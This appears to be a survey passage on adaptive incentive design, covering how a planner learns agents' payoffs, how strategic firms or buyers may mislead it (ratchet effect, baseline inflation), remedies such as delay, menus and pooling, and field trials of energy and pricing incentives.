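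If the average payments were any different, one of the roads would have given the firm more than 1.55 a day, and a no-regret firm can't keep passing up a better road. This method, like the steering method of Zhang and colleagues, works even for agents who don't know their own rewards at the start and have to learn them.

The number of rounds the planner needs to learn the agent's rewards to within ε grows as 1/ε². No method can do much better, because a no-regret agent can act for a while as if its rewards were slightly different. If its regret can be as large as C√T, the planner needs at least C²/(4ε²) rounds. With C = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 2,500 rounds, whereas binary search needs about seven if the agent knows its rewards and never makes a mistake.

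When there are several agents, the planner studies them one at a time. To learn how firm 1 values the two depots when firm 2 is at the new one, the planner pays firm 2 generously to go there and adjusts firm 1's payments as above. It then repeats this for every other combination. The planner also uses a signal to tell each agent whether it is being studied or which action it should take. The proof assumes that agents have no regret for each signal separately, which prevents an agent from using gains from one stage to ignore its incentives in the next.

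The number of rounds is polynomial in the number of combinations of actions, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. The method is therefore practical only for small games. In the worst case, the total payment also has to grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

Once the planner has learned the payoffs, it can compute the best combination of advice and payments for its own objective and steer the agents there. It adds a little to each payment to allow for errors in its estimates. The paper proves that the planner's average result, after payments, falls short of the best achievable by at most order T^(-1/4). The exponent is the same as when the payoffs are known from the start, so not knowing them mainly affects the constants, which can be very large. The payments don't have to shrink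 to zero here, because the planner may prefer an outcome that is worth paying for indefinitely.

The ability to pay is important for this result. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) studies a planner that can influence a no-regret agent only through its own moves in the game. Without further assumptions about how the agent learns, the planner can't steer it to the outcome the planner would get by committing to a strategy against an agent that responds optimally.

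Even with unlimited payments, the planner can't learn about an effect on firm 1 that depends only on where firm 2 goes, like the insurance premium in the earlier example. It can therefore learn that each firm wants to be where the other is, but not whether the two would be better off meeting at the old depot or the new one. To choose the better depot for the firms, it would have to ask them or look at their accounts.

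## Agents who distort what the planner learns

Two hauliers have a reason to exaggerate if they know that their answers will decide which depot stays open. They have a similar reason to mislead an authority that only watches their traffic. If a firm knows that the authority will use today's traffic to set tomorrow's toll, it may accept a loss today to get a lower toll later. Most adaptive methods assume that agents are myopic and never do this.

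### What firm 2 gains by pretending

The road authority again wants 100 trips a day from each firm. It knows everything except c_2, which is 5, and it sets no tolls on the first day. If firm 2 is honest, firm 1 makes 100 trips, firm 2 makes 200, and firm 2's cost is -4. If firm 2 instead behaves as though c_2 were 4, each firm makes about 133 trips and firm 2's cost is -28/9, which is 8/9 higher. Measuring trips in hundreds, the authority then computes c_2 = 4/3 + 8/3 = 4 and sets toll slopes of (1, 1) instead of (1, 2).

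Firm 2's gain from then on depends on the form of the charge and on whether the authority keeps learning:

| Charge | What happens after the first day | Firm 2's daily cost after honesty | Firm 2's daily cost after deception | Daily gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_i x_i | authority never re-estimates; firm 2 stops pretending | -1 | -25/9 | 16/9 |
| p_i x_i | authority re-estimates daily; firm 2 keeps pretending | -1 | -2 | 1 |
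| p_i (x_i - 1) | authority re-estimates daily; firm 2 keeps pretending | -3 | -3 | 0 |
| p_i (x_i - 1) | firm 2 stops pretending; authority has not yet corrected the toll | -3 | -34/9 | 7/9 |

With the plain toll p_i x_i, firm 2 recovers the cost of its deception within a day. If firm 2 keeps pretending, the authority cannot tell, because each firm makes exactly 100 trips a day, but it collects 2 a day instead of 3. If firm 2 stops pretending and the authority isn't monitoring traffic, traffic rises to 233 lorries a day on a bridge built for 200.

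The charge p_i (x_i - 1) removes the gain from constant pretence, because firm 2 pays nothing at the target whatever its slope. But firm 2 can still profit by misleading the authority once and then behaving honestly under a toll that is too low, if the authority corrects the toll slowly. Misleading the authority loses the firm 8/9, and each day at that low toll gains it 7/9. An authority that re-estimates daily will see traffic of (0.67, 1.67), compute c_2 = 5 and correct the toll the next day, so the firm loses more than it gains. If the authority corrects only half of its error each day, as a precaution against noise, the gains add up to about 1.26 and the deception is profitable.

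The numbers also depend on how firm 1 reacts. Most of the 8/9 that firm 2 loses on the first day comes from firm 1 filling the space on the road. If firm 1 had no time to react and made its usual 100 trips, firm 2 could create the same impression with 150 trips, losing only 0.25.

The example shows that the fixed part of a charge, which has no effect on honest firms' traffic, can have a large effect on whether they stay honest. It doesn't show that p_i (x_i - 1) keeps firms honest in general, because the authority chose its target without regard to the firms' costs. If the authority wanted to minimize the firms' total costs, it would give the whole road to the firm with the higher c, and then both firms would want to overstate c.

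### Reaching the target is not the same as learning the truth

Ratliff and Fiez describe their aim as "asymptotic or approximate" incentive compatibility, meaning that the agents' responses converge to the planner's target and the payments to their desired values. In economics, incentive compatibility means that each agent does best by acting according to its true type.

The third row of the table satisfies the first definition but not the second. From the second day on, both firms make 100 trips and pay nothing, as the authority intended, while firm 2 keeps acting as if c_2 were 4. The authority's estimate will never improve, because every new response confirms it.

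Ratliff and Fiez's proofs rule this out by assuming that agents never consider what the planner will infer. The weaker no-regret assumption also rules it out. If firm 2 pretended forever under the plain toll, it could lower its cost by 0.25 on any given day by making 150 trips, so its regret would grow in proportion to the number of days.

### The ratchet effect

Economists encountered this problem in centrally planned economies and called it the ratchet effect. A factory that exceeded its quota could expect a higher quota the next year, so its managers had a reason to hold back.

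*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models the ratchet effect with two periods and a firm whose productivity is either high or low. The planner pays a fixed sum plus a bonus per unit of output. It revises both after seeing the first period's output, and can't commit in advance to the new terms. If it has learned that the firm is productive, it sets the second fixed sum so low that the firm makes no profit. A productive firm that imitates an unproductive one gives up some profit in the first period but keeps some in the second.

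What the planner learns depends on which of these is larger. When the bonus is small, the productive firm loses little by imitating the less productive type, so both types produce the same amount. When the bonus is large, the productive firm reveals itself. At intermediate bonuses, it randomizes between the two outputs. In the paper's example, the cost of producing y is ky²/(2θ), where θ is productivity. Suppose the productive firm's θ is 25% higher than the other type's and the firm values the second period at 90% of the first. To make the firm reveal itself for certain, the planner then has to offer a bonus about 2.1 times the one it would pay if it knew θ.

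The payment needed to make a firm reveal how productive it is may well be more than the information is worth. Freixas and colleagues find that the planner should sometimes pay extra in the first period to get this information. But when the two types of firm are similar and the future matters a lot, the planner does better to let the productive firm hide its type.

The planner is worse off when there are many possible types instead of two. Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, studied a regulator who reimburses a firm's costs but doesn't know how efficient the firm is. They proved that if efficiency can take any value in a range, no first-period scheme makes every type reveal itself. A firm that imitates a slightly less efficient one loses almost nothing in the first period, because its choice is still close to its best one, but it gains later in proportion to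 how much it understated its efficiency.

Firm 2 can do the same on a day when firm 1 doesn't react. To understate c_2 by 0.1, it makes 195 trips instead of 200, which costs it 0.0025. Under the plain toll, the understatement saves it 0.1 a day for as long as it keeps pretending.

Laffont and Tirole also show that a regulator able to commit to a future scheme would offer the best one-period scheme twice, ignoring what it learned from the first period. They doubt that a regulator can make this commitment, because today's administration can't bind the next one. The result is awkward for adaptive design, since the method's purpose is to use what the planner has learned.

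### Sellers who announce how they will learn

Computer scientists usually assume that the planner announces its learning algorithm at the start and commits to following it. The agent then chooses its best strategy against that algorithm.

In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) study online advertising auctions with only one bidder. In each round the seller names a price, and the buyer, whose value is fixed and private, accepts or refuses. If the buyer refuses every price above a few cents, an ordinary learning algorithm will learn to charge that little. The seller then has almost no regret by the usual measure, because no fixed price would have earned more given those refusals. Amin and colleagues therefore measure strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest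 buyer.

Their simplest algorithm starts at a price of 1, the highest possible value, and lowers the price by a small percentage after each refusal. Discounting limits the buyer's patience. If a payoff in the next round is worth γ times as much as one now, all future rounds together count as about T_γ = 1/(1 - γ) rounds, which Amin and colleagues call the buyer's horizon. At price p, refusing once more costs the buyer v - p now but saves it a small part of p in every later round.

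With 10,000 rounds, the recommended price reduction is about 1% per refusal. A buyer with γ = 0.9 has a horizon of 10 rounds and holds out until the price is about 0.91v. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 rounds, and the buyer may wait until the price is about half of v.

The seller's regret over T rounds is at most of order T_γ√T. Amin and colleagues also prove that no pricing algorithm can guarantee regret below order T_γ. If the buyer doesn't discount, regret grows in proportion to T.

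Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, call a related result the No Learning Theorem. If the buyer is as patient as the seller and the seller knows how likely each of the buyer's possible values is, no policy that adjusts prices to past purchases earns more on average than the best fixed price. In their example, the buyer's value is 8, 35 or 96 with equal probability. A seller who knew the value would earn 46.3 per round on average. The best fixed price, 96, earns 32, and learning cannot improve on that. If the seller cut the price after refusals, a buyer with a value of 96 could also refuse and get the lower price.

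Albert and colleagues argue that pricing is an exception. Learning helps when the seller can charge only 22, 40 or 61. The best fixed policy earns 23.3 per round. Over two rounds, the seller does better by charging 61 first, then charging 61 again if the buyer accepts or drawing the second price at random from 22 and 61, with an average of 35, if the buyer refuses. The buyer with a value of 96 prefers buying twice at 61, for a surplus of 70, to buying once at an average price of 35, for a surplus of 61. This policy earns 26.2 per round, less than the 32 the seller could earn by charging 96.

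They then prove that in randomly generated games between a leader and a follower, the probability that learning helps approaches one as the number of possible follower types grows. In their proof, the leader watches for many rounds and acts on what it has learned only in the last one. To gain in that round, a follower would have to imitate another type in all the earlier ones, and it would lose more by doing so than it could gain at the end.

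This is encouraging, but the proof guarantees only a small benefit. A leader that uses its knowledge once in a thousand rounds gains very little per round, although the best policy may do better. The proof also relies on a finite number of types, some of which respond in clearly different ways. In the road example, however, c_2 can take any value, and a firm can imitate one with a slightly different c_2 at almost no cost.

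The pricing results probably overstate the road authority's difficulty in another way. A seller wants the money that the buyer is trying to keep, whereas an authority that wants 100 trips from each firm and no payments isn't competing with the firms for money.

### Delaying the response

If an agent discounts the future, the planner can make deception less attractive by waiting before it uses a response. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, turned this into a general method. Suppose the agent's payoff in each round is between 0 and 1, and the planner ignores each response for D rounds. Everything the agent can gain by distorting that response then comes at least D rounds later and is worth at most γ^D/(1 - γ) today. With

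D = T_γ log(T_γ/ε), rounded up,

this is at most ε, so the agent will never give up more than ε in any round to mislead the planner. Haghtalab and colleagues can then use methods for myopic agents, provided those methods tolerate small errors.

For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the delay is 70 rounds. For a firm that discounts at 5% a year and faces a new toll every day, the formula gives about 260 years. The formula covers the worst case, and a shorter delay may be enough in a particular game. Still, the 260-year figure suggests that delay alone won't restrain an established company.

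Firm 2 would be easier to deter if it were very impatient. Suppose γ is 0.9 per day, and the authority measures traffic on one day, waits D days and then sets a permanent plain toll. With the deception in the first row of the table, firm 2 loses 8/9 at once and gains 16/9 a day from day D on. The deception stops being profitable when D reaches 29, but the authority then has to put up with 300 lorries a day on the bridge for those 29 days.

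Delay reduces the size of the lie but doesn't eliminate it. If firm 1 doesn't react on the day of the measurement, understating c_2 by a small amount e costs firm 2 only e²/4. After a delay of 60 days, firm 2 still does best by understating c_2 by about 0.05. The authority could probably tolerate an error of 1%.

A sacrifice can also affect the planner's estimate more than its size suggests. A firm's cost is nearly flat around its best choice, so by giving up only 0.01 it can change its traffic by 10 trips, which shifts the authority's estimate of c_2 by 0.2. The planner therefore has to choose a very small ε. The delay grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so making ε a hundred times smaller lengthens the delay by less than five horizons.

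In the pricing problem, Haghtalab and colleagues combine delay with binary search. The seller offers the midpoint of its current interval for v only once. It then waits about T_γ log(T_γ/ε) rounds before acting on the answer, and during the wait it charges a price that the buyer is sure to accept. After the wait, it cuts the interval by a quarter instead of a half, to allow for a small lie. The seller's regret is at most of order log T + T_γ log T_γ, because it makes sales during the delays.

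This method requires the seller to know γ. For some games, Haghtalab and colleagues remove that requirement by running several searches at once, with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. A search with too short a delay may give a wrong answer, so the planner drops the searches with the shortest delays until the remaining ones agree.

*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) uses delay in a harder setting. The agent has a new private type in every round, reports it truthfully or not, and then takes a hidden action. The planner observes only the reports and its own rewards. Once the delay has made the agent nearly myopic, the planner runs tests similar to binary search to learn what each type prefers. It then chooses a scheme that allows for the remaining uncertainty about those preferences. Its regret grows roughly as √T, about as good a rate as in many problems without strategic agents.

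### Offering a menu instead of a price

When a buyer refuses an offer, the seller loses the whole sale. In *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing*, Zuo (2026) reduces this loss by having the seller offer a choice between the whole item and slightly less of it at a lower price. "Less" can mean a smaller quantity, a lower level of service or a lower probability of receiving the item.

Let the seller know that v lies in an interval of width d whose lower end is a. The two options are

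- a share 1 - d of the item for (1 - d)a
- the whole item for a + d²/2.

A buyer who thinks only of the current round prefers the whole item exactly when v is above the midpoint, a + d/2. For example, if v lies between 0.4 and 0.8, the seller offers 60% of the item for 0.24 or all of it for 0.48. A buyer with v = 0.6 has a surplus of 0.12 either way. The seller learns as much as it would from a yes-or-no offer at 0.6, but it makes a sale whichever option the buyer chooses. As the interval shrinks, the smaller option approaches the whole item, and the seller gives up less revenue to learn which half of the interval contains v.

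Combined with waiting periods, this reduces regret to order T_γ, however long the relationship lasts. Zuo proves that no menu can achieve a lower order. Ignoring constants, for a horizon of 10 rounds and a relationship of 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 1,000 in Amin and colleagues, 32 in Haghtalab and colleagues, and 10 in Zuo.

A toll that varies with the number of trips is already a kind of menu, since the firm can choose any point on it. This is why one honest response was enough to reveal c_2.

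Zuo also compares learning from choices with asking the buyer for v. For a single buyer with a fixed value, the seller can convert any adaptive menu into a mechanism in which the buyer reports v truthfully, without losing revenue, and can also do the reverse. The seller therefore loses revenue to the buyer's private information even when reports are truthful, either through lost sales to buyers with low values or through surplus left to buyers with high ones.

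### Reports, bought data and baselines

Planners often learn from reports as well as from behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers sellers who set prices from characteristics that buyers can alter at some cost. Buyers alter them to look less willing to pay. A seller who treats the altered characteristics as accurate charges too little, and more data doesn't help, because the pricing rule causes the distortion. The seller's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

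The seller can remedy this by charging random prices for a while. A price that doesn't depend on the buyer's characteristics gives the buyer no reason to alter them, so the seller sees the true ones. If the seller also knows how much alterations cost buyers, its regret grows only as √T. The road authority's random tolls in an earlier section served a different purpose, and they wouldn't stop firm 2 from distorting its behavior if the authority later used the results to set firm 2's toll.

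Some people who supply data have no stake in how the planner uses them but find accuracy tiresome. Ratliff and colleagues point to crowdsourced data for machine learning, where contributors may make too little effort and a few may deliberately submit bad data. A planner can address the lack of effort by paying for agreement with other sources. Say that the authority hires people to count lorries. A counter who works for e hours makes an error with variance 1/e, and each hour costs the counter 1. The authority pays

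A - k (y - ŷ)²,

where y is the counter's figure, ŷ is an unbiased prediction from the other counters' independent figures, and A is a fixed sum. More effort reduces the expected penalty by reducing k/e, so the counter minimizes k/e + e and works for √k hours. With k = 4, that is two hours. A deliberate error of size b adds kb² to the expected penalty, so honesty is best as long as the other counters are honest.

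The last condition is a weakness, because if all the counters agree to add 50 lorries, each of them loses money by being honest. Another difficulty arises when two authorities buy the same counts. If they use penalties k_1 and k_2, the counter works for √(k_1 + k_2) hours. The hours depend only on the total penalty, so each authority would like the other to provide it. The method also doesn't help with firm 2's report of its own c_2, because no other firm's data can predict it.

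The most familiar example of this problem occurs in electricity programmes that pay customers for using less than their usual amount, or baseline. Customers can earn more by using extra electricity beforehand to raise their baseline, which is known as baseline inflation. Ratliff and colleagues warn that many existing programmes are not robust to this manipulation.

A variant of the road example shows how strong the temptation is. Suppose firm 1 always makes 100 trips. Instead of charging a toll, the authority pays firm 2 at a rate of 2 for every hundred trips below its baseline, which is its traffic on one earlier day. If firm 2 is honest, its baseline is 200 trips, and it cuts its traffic to 100 and receives 2 a day. If it makes 250 trips on the baseline day, it loses 0.25 once but receives an extra 1 on every day of the programme. Its best choice is to add 100 trips to the baseline for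 each day the programme will last, so even for a single day of payments it would send 300 lorries over the bridge on the baseline day.

The marginal payment is the same as under the charge 2(x_2 - 1), which also rewards the firm for staying below a reference level. But the charge's reference level is fixed at 100 trips, so firm 2 can't influence it. A fixed reference level makes it hard to attract participants to a voluntary programme, however. Firm 2's cost would be -3 if it joined and -4 if it didn't, so it would stay out. The customers who join would tend to be those already below the reference level, so the utility would pay them without their changing what they do.

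### What the remedies cost

A truthful mechanism can work when the planner wants the outcome with the lowest total cost. In a Groves mechanism, the two firms report c_1 and c_2, the authority divides the road to minimize their total nominal costs, and each firm pays the amount by which its presence raises the other's cost. With honest reports, firm 2 makes 250 trips and firm 1 makes none. Firm 1 alone would have a cost of -4, so firm 2 pays 4 and ends up with a cost of -2.25. If firm 2 reported c_2 = 4.5 instead, it would get 225 trips, still pay 4, and end up with a higher cost of -2.19.

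The firms can defeat this mechanism by colluding. Firm 1 gets no trips if it reports any value below 5, so it loses nothing by reporting c_1 = 0. Firm 2's payment then falls from 4 to zero, and the two can share the saving. The authority also has to promise never to use the reports for anything else, since a firm that expects its report to raise next year's toll again has a reason to misreport, as in the ratchet problem.

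Pooling removes the motive to lie by setting each agent's price from other agents' data. Amin and colleagues note that buyers have no reason to lie if the seller meets a new buyer in every round and sets the price only from earlier buyers' decisions. Pooling works well for large groups of similar agents. With a thousand similar firms and a toll based on their average c, a firm that understates its own c by 0.1 lowers its toll by 0.0001 per hundred trips. If the lie costs the firm 0.0025, the firm needs 25 days to recover that cost, compared with a fraction of a day without pooling.

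Pooling works badly when there are only two firms and they differ. If the authority sets firm 1's toll as though c_1 were 5 and firm 2's as though c_2 were 4, the slopes are (2, 1) instead of (1, 2). Firm 2 then makes 200 trips and firm 1 makes none. With a thousand firms, pooling is also open to joint manipulation, because they all gain if a trade association persuades them to hold back together.

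Turnover has much the same effect as impatience. Haghtalab and colleagues point out that γ can represent an agent's uncertainty about whether it will take part in later rounds. A driver with a 10% chance of leaving a platform each day behaves as though γ were at most 0.9. But the planner seldom controls turnover, and when an agent leaves, what the planner learned about that agent becomes useless.

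Slow updating is the only one of these remedies that works on a single long-lived agent without asking it anything, but it leaves the wrong incentives in place for a long time. The planner must also keep its promise to wait, even after it has seen information it would like to use. A road authority might do this by writing the date of the next toll review into law.

Turnover and pooling would help little with two permanent haulage firms. The authority would probably do better to choose a target that doesn't depend on their costs, make payments zero at that target, and correct its estimates quickly. Firm 2 could still lie about c_2, but in the example it would gain nothing by lying persistently and would lose slightly by lying once.

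## Tests with people

To test adaptive incentive design fully, a planner must offer people an incentive, learn from their responses, change the incentive and measure whether the change helped. Most of the experiments described here that estimated people's preferences stopped before changing the incentive. *Adaptive Incentive Engineering in Citizen-Centric AI* (Koohy, Buermann and colleagues, 2024) describes the practical use of adaptive incentives as "very limited", partly because of a gap between research and practice.

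### The lighting game at Berkeley

Office workers usually don't pay for the electricity they use at work. In March 2014, a group at Berkeley began a "social game" that gave the 20 occupants of one office a reason to use less. Each occupant could vote online for a lighting level between 0 and 100% of the maximum, and the average vote set the level. Occupants earned points by voting for less than 90%, the level before the game, and the lowest votes earned the most. More points meant a better chance in a lottery for three gift cards. An occupant who was present but didn't vote counted as voting for a default level, which the researchers set at 20%, then 10%, 60% and finally 90%.

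Konstantakopoulos, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Social Game for Building Energy Efficiency*, report that the office used 2,185 kWh for lighting over 101 days and saved about 601 kWh, which they call a 27.5% reduction. If 2,185 kWh was the office's use during the game, it would otherwise have used 2,786 kWh, and the reduction is 21.6%.

The saving is measured against the old lighting level, not against a similar office that had no game. Some of it came from the lower defaults, which dimmed the lights even if nobody voted. To separate this effect from that of the points, the researchers raised the default to the old level of 90% for the last 13 days. The office still saved about 3 kWh a day, half the average for the whole trial. So the points probably changed people's votes, although by then the occupants had also had nearly three months to get used to dimmer lights.

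### How well the estimates predicted votes

Konstantakopoulos and colleagues modelled each occupant's utility as comfort plus a weight θ times the logarithm of the occupant's share of the points. They estimated θ by assuming that the votes were close to a Nash equilibrium, then predicted the next day's votes by computing the equilibrium of the estimated game. The mean squared error was 12.5, compared with 13.4 for a forecast that repeated each person's previous vote and 17.0 for one that used the default. The 7% improvement over repeating the previous vote is weak evidence that the occupants were near equilibrium, since people who voted out of habit would have been almost as predictable.

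The estimates also treated every vote as strictly inside the allowed range, although some occupants often voted 0. A vote of 0 gives only a bound, like the response of a firm that a high toll keeps off the road. In a group of ten, an occupant who votes 0 must have a θ of at least about 3,700 if the average vote is 20, and at least about 7,900 if it is 40.

This may explain an odd pattern in the results. Occupant 8, who mostly voted 0, had an estimated daytime θ of about 2,800 when the default was 10%, 3,400 at 20%, 5,700 at 60% and 9,500 at 90%. It seems more likely that this person kept voting 0 while the higher defaults raised the average than that they came to care three times as much about winning, as the estimates imply. The trial therefore can't show whether the occupants' preferences were stable.

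Konstantakopoulos, Ratliff and colleagues (2017), in *A Robust Utility Learning Framework via Inverse Optimization*, returned to the game with 285 days of data, 6,885 votes and a method that allows for votes at the limits. They reported forecasts for the period with a 20% default and kept a fifth of those data for testing. The table gives the root mean square error of the forecast average vote, on the scale from 0 to 100:

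| Method | Vote by vote | Daily averages |
|---|---|---|
| constrained least squares | 22.5 | 9.4 |
| best method that combines many estimates from resampled data | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| least squares, adjusted for correlations between occupants | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| best combined method, with the same adjustment | 6.4 | 1.6 |

Least squares is easy to update after each response, so it is attractive for adaptive incentives, but it did much worse than the other methods. For occupant 8, it produced a utility that gave comfort more weight than winning. Adjusting for correlations removed most of the error, and Konstantakopoulos and colleagues suggest using this version in adaptive schemes. They think the correlations may reveal coalitions between occupants, but the model leaves out daylight, so a dark afternoon could also produce them.

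The test was also small. It covered a fifth of a 42-day period with 220 votes, or about 44 votes and eight daily averages. On individual votes, the best method's mean absolute error was 1.84 times a benchmark that is normally the average error from repeating the last value. The benchmark has an advantage here because it uses the latest average, which one new vote changes only slightly. Still, a building manager who only wanted to forecast the lighting would have little use for the game model. The model is useful if it predicts how people will vote under an incentive they haven't faced yet, which these forecasts didn't test.

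Occupants could also game the average. Suppose four people vote 50 and a fifth wants the lights at 60. The fifth person can get that level by voting 100, because (4 × 50 + 100)/5 = 60. The model would then treat 100 as the level the person wants. Konstantakopoulos and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but leave it to later work on incentive design.

### A redesign that stayed in simulation

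In a companion paper with the same main title, *Social Game for Building Energy Efficiency*, Ratliff, Jin and colleagues (2014) used the estimated utilities to choose a better default and total number of points. In simulation, the best new scheme gave the building manager a daily payoff of $5.43, compared with $2.42 for the best scheme already tried. The payoff includes the occupants' satisfaction, converted into dollars, as well as the energy saved.

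The new schemes would hand out between 142,000 and 200,000 points a day, whereas the four earlier schemes in the comparison all used 7,000. Since the number of points hadn't varied, the data couldn't show how people respond to it, and the predicted gain came from the assumed form of the utility function. If the chance of winning depends on a person's share of the points, giving everyone 20 times as many would make the game look more generous without changing anyone's chance of winning.

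The prize was a bigger problem because it cost $100 a week, or $20 per working day. At full power the lights used about 25 kWh a day, worth $3 at the campus rate of 12 cents per kWh, so even switching them off completely wouldn't have paid for the lottery. Ratliff and colleagues acknowledged that the scheme lost money in this office. They planned a game in Singapore for more than 1,000 people, where the same prize could influence many more participants.

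In slides about the project, Ratliff wrote that the team was implementing an online algorithm to learn utilities and redesign the incentives. In 2017, the group still described this as a goal. None of the three papers reports votes under an incentive chosen using the estimates.

Later work at Berkeley turned to hourly energy prices. In *Prospective Experiment for Reinforcement Learning on Demand Response*, Spangher and Spanos proposed letting a learning algorithm set the prices in a similar game. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Energy Pricing in Office Demand Response* (2021) studied the idea with 500 simulated office workers.

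### Student rooms in Singapore

A related game took place in student housing at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, in autumn 2017 and spring 2018. Konstantakopoulos, Barkan and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Learning and Gamification Approach to Energy Conservation*, invited 72 students in single rooms to take part. Students earned points for the percentage by which they cut their use of each device below their own earlier use, which sensors had recorded for about a month before each game. Points again improved their chances in a lottery for gift cards, held every two weeks. Average weekday use, in minutes a day, was as follows:

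| Device | Before autumn game | During autumn game | Before spring game | During spring game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ceiling light | 418 | 394 | 452 | 314 |
| desk light | 402 | 158 | 430 | 105 |
| ceiling fan | 664 | 538 | 777 | 542 |
| air conditioning | not in the game | not in the game | 470 | 226 |

Use of every device fell during the game, and it fell more at weekends, when air conditioning use dropped by 80%. But the comparison is only with use before the game, so weather, exams and weekends away from campus could also have contributed.

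The table also shows that students used all three of the original devices more in the month before the spring game than they had before the autumn game. They may have gone back to their old habits once the prizes stopped, those who had played in autumn may have inflated their baselines, and some of the residents may have been new. The averages can't separate these explanations, but none of them suggests a lasting saving.

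Konstantakopoulos and colleagues also predicted when two of the students would have each device switched on. Their best model, a neural network, scored between 0.85 and 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, it used recent readings from the room, which made prediction easier because a fan that is on now will usually still be on a minute later. Without those readings, the scores fell to between 0.62 and 0.83.

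### Electricity rewards and parking prices

The trial closest to an adaptive design involved about 13,000 households in California, assigned at random to different treatments or a control group. Over 14 months, the company OhmConnect messaged households an hour in advance, asking them to use less electricity, usually for a reward. In *Reinventing Residential Demand Response*, Gillan, Zhou and Balandat (2021) found that households cut their consumption by 12–14%, but the size of the reward seemed to make no difference.

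In the first 90 days after a household enrolled, the company tested different reward levels. In the next 90 days, it used households' past behaviour to decide which to offer high rewards and which to offer low ones. Gillan and colleagues found that this targeting could significantly lower the programme's cost.

The trial is evidence that a planner can use past responses to set better rewards, but it tested only one round of targeting, not a continuing process of learning and revision. The saving also depends on what targeting is compared with. If households respond to the message but hardly at all to the amount, the planner could offer everyone the smallest reward without learning anything about individuals. Past reductions are also partly luck, so a household that happened to be out during several events looks very responsive at first and less so later. If households knew that their past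 reductions affected their future rewards, they would have a reason to distort those reductions.

Other electricity trials can show which incentives and technologies work, but not whether a planner gains by revising an incentive as it learns. In a Texas field experiment reported by Utility Dive, higher prices at critical peak times cut consumption by 14%, while information had little effect. Shaffer and Wolak (2025) randomized the timing of peak events separately for each household and compared fully automated systems, app-controlled devices and manual adjustments.

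San Francisco's SFpark programme, which began in 2011, adjusted parking prices in a continuing loop. It raised meter prices on blocks that were too full, lowered them on blocks that were too empty, and then counted the cars again. This resembles the social-gradient rule, because the city needs a target and a measure of occupancy but no estimate of what parking is worth to each driver.

Seattle's transport department now uses a data-based model of occupancy to help set parking prices, according to *Co-Design of Information and Incentives in Societal-Scale Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ratliff, 2021). It previously relied on a single day's count each year. Ratliff's team was still designing experiments to find out where the city should collect data, and the paper gives no comparison with streets that kept fixed prices.

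### A redistribution rule trained on human play

An early experiment at DeepMind went further by having the planner learn a rule from people's behaviour and then try it on new people. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used an investment game with four players and ten rounds. In each round, players received coins and chose how many to put into a common fund. The fund multiplied the contributions by 1.6, and a rule divided the result among the players. One player always received 10 coins a round, and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10.

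The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate human players and their votes. They then trained a planner to win the votes of these simulated players, tested its rule on people, added the new data and repeated the process. In the final tests, new players tried two rules and voted for the one they wanted to use in another game for money:

| Rival rule | Share of votes for the learned rule |
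|---|---|
| everyone gets an equal share of the fund | 66.2% |
| each player gets back 1.6 times their own contribution | 60.8% |
| shares depend on the fraction of their coins that players contribute | 54.5% |
| a rule trained on simulated players who maximize their own return | 57.2% |
| human referees, trained and paid for each vote they won | 63.3% |

The first three comparisons involved 2,508 people, the fourth 736 and the last 244. The learned rule was close to the rule based on fractions, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. When the players' incomes were most unequal, the votes for these two rules did not differ reliably.

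The fourth comparison matters for adaptive design because planners usually assume that agents are self-interested. When incomes were unequal, the rule trained on self-interested players gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. When incomes were equal, this rule was as popular as the one trained on human data. Whether a model of self-interest is good enough may therefore depend on the setting.

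An earlier experiment with 756 people shows how far players can be from equilibrium. If each player gets back 1.6 times their own contribution, a self-interested player should contribute everything from the start, whatever the others do. But contributions rose over the ten rounds as players learned how the rule worked. The richer player contributed less when the others were poorer, although the others' income did not affect the richer player's return. A planner that treated the first few rounds as an equilibrium would therefore have misjudged what the players wanted. Even in later rounds, it would have missed part of what they wanted if it had assumed they cared only about their own returns.

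Koster and colleagues improved their rule between experiments, not while people were playing. The final rule had no memory, so it couldn't learn about a particular group. A 2024 follow-up by much of the same team used a shared resource that players could exhaust. The new planner adjusted its payments to the amount left and temporarily gave less to players who returned little. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that they could explain to players. It worked about as well and was more popular. Explaining the rule matters because, as Koohy and colleagues point out, a rule that makes honesty the best choice achieves little if people don't understand it and try to beat it anyway.

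### A fair comparison

A fair trial would compare an adaptive rule with the best fixed rule chosen using the same initial data. Suppose a utility wants residents to use less electricity at peak times. It first tries several reward levels, in random order, in a pilot group of buildings. It uses the results to choose the best fixed reward and the starting point for the adaptive rule. It then randomly assigns other buildings to the fixed reward, the adaptive reward or no reward. It should assign whole buildings because neighbours may compete for the same reward or copy each other.

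Before the trial, the utility publishes the measure for comparing the rules. A reasonable choice is the cost of electricity plus all payments, with a penalty for missing the target. Suppose electricity costs 100 per building each month without rewards, and both rules meet the target. If the fixed rule saves 12 and pays out 4, the total is 92. If the adaptive rule saves 13 and pays out 6, the total is 93, so it does worse despite saving more electricity. The measure must include the days when the utility experiments under the adaptive rule. The utility should also report payments separately, since a government might count them as transfers rather than a loss.

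Halfway through, the utility changes the target from a 10% cut to a 20% cut, on a date residents don't know in advance. For a fair comparison, the utility uses the pilot data to choose the fixed rule's reward for each target beforehand. If the adaptive rule estimates preferences, the utility also publishes its prediction of how residents will respond to the new reward. This tests the main advantage of estimation, which is that the rule can adjust quickly to a new target.

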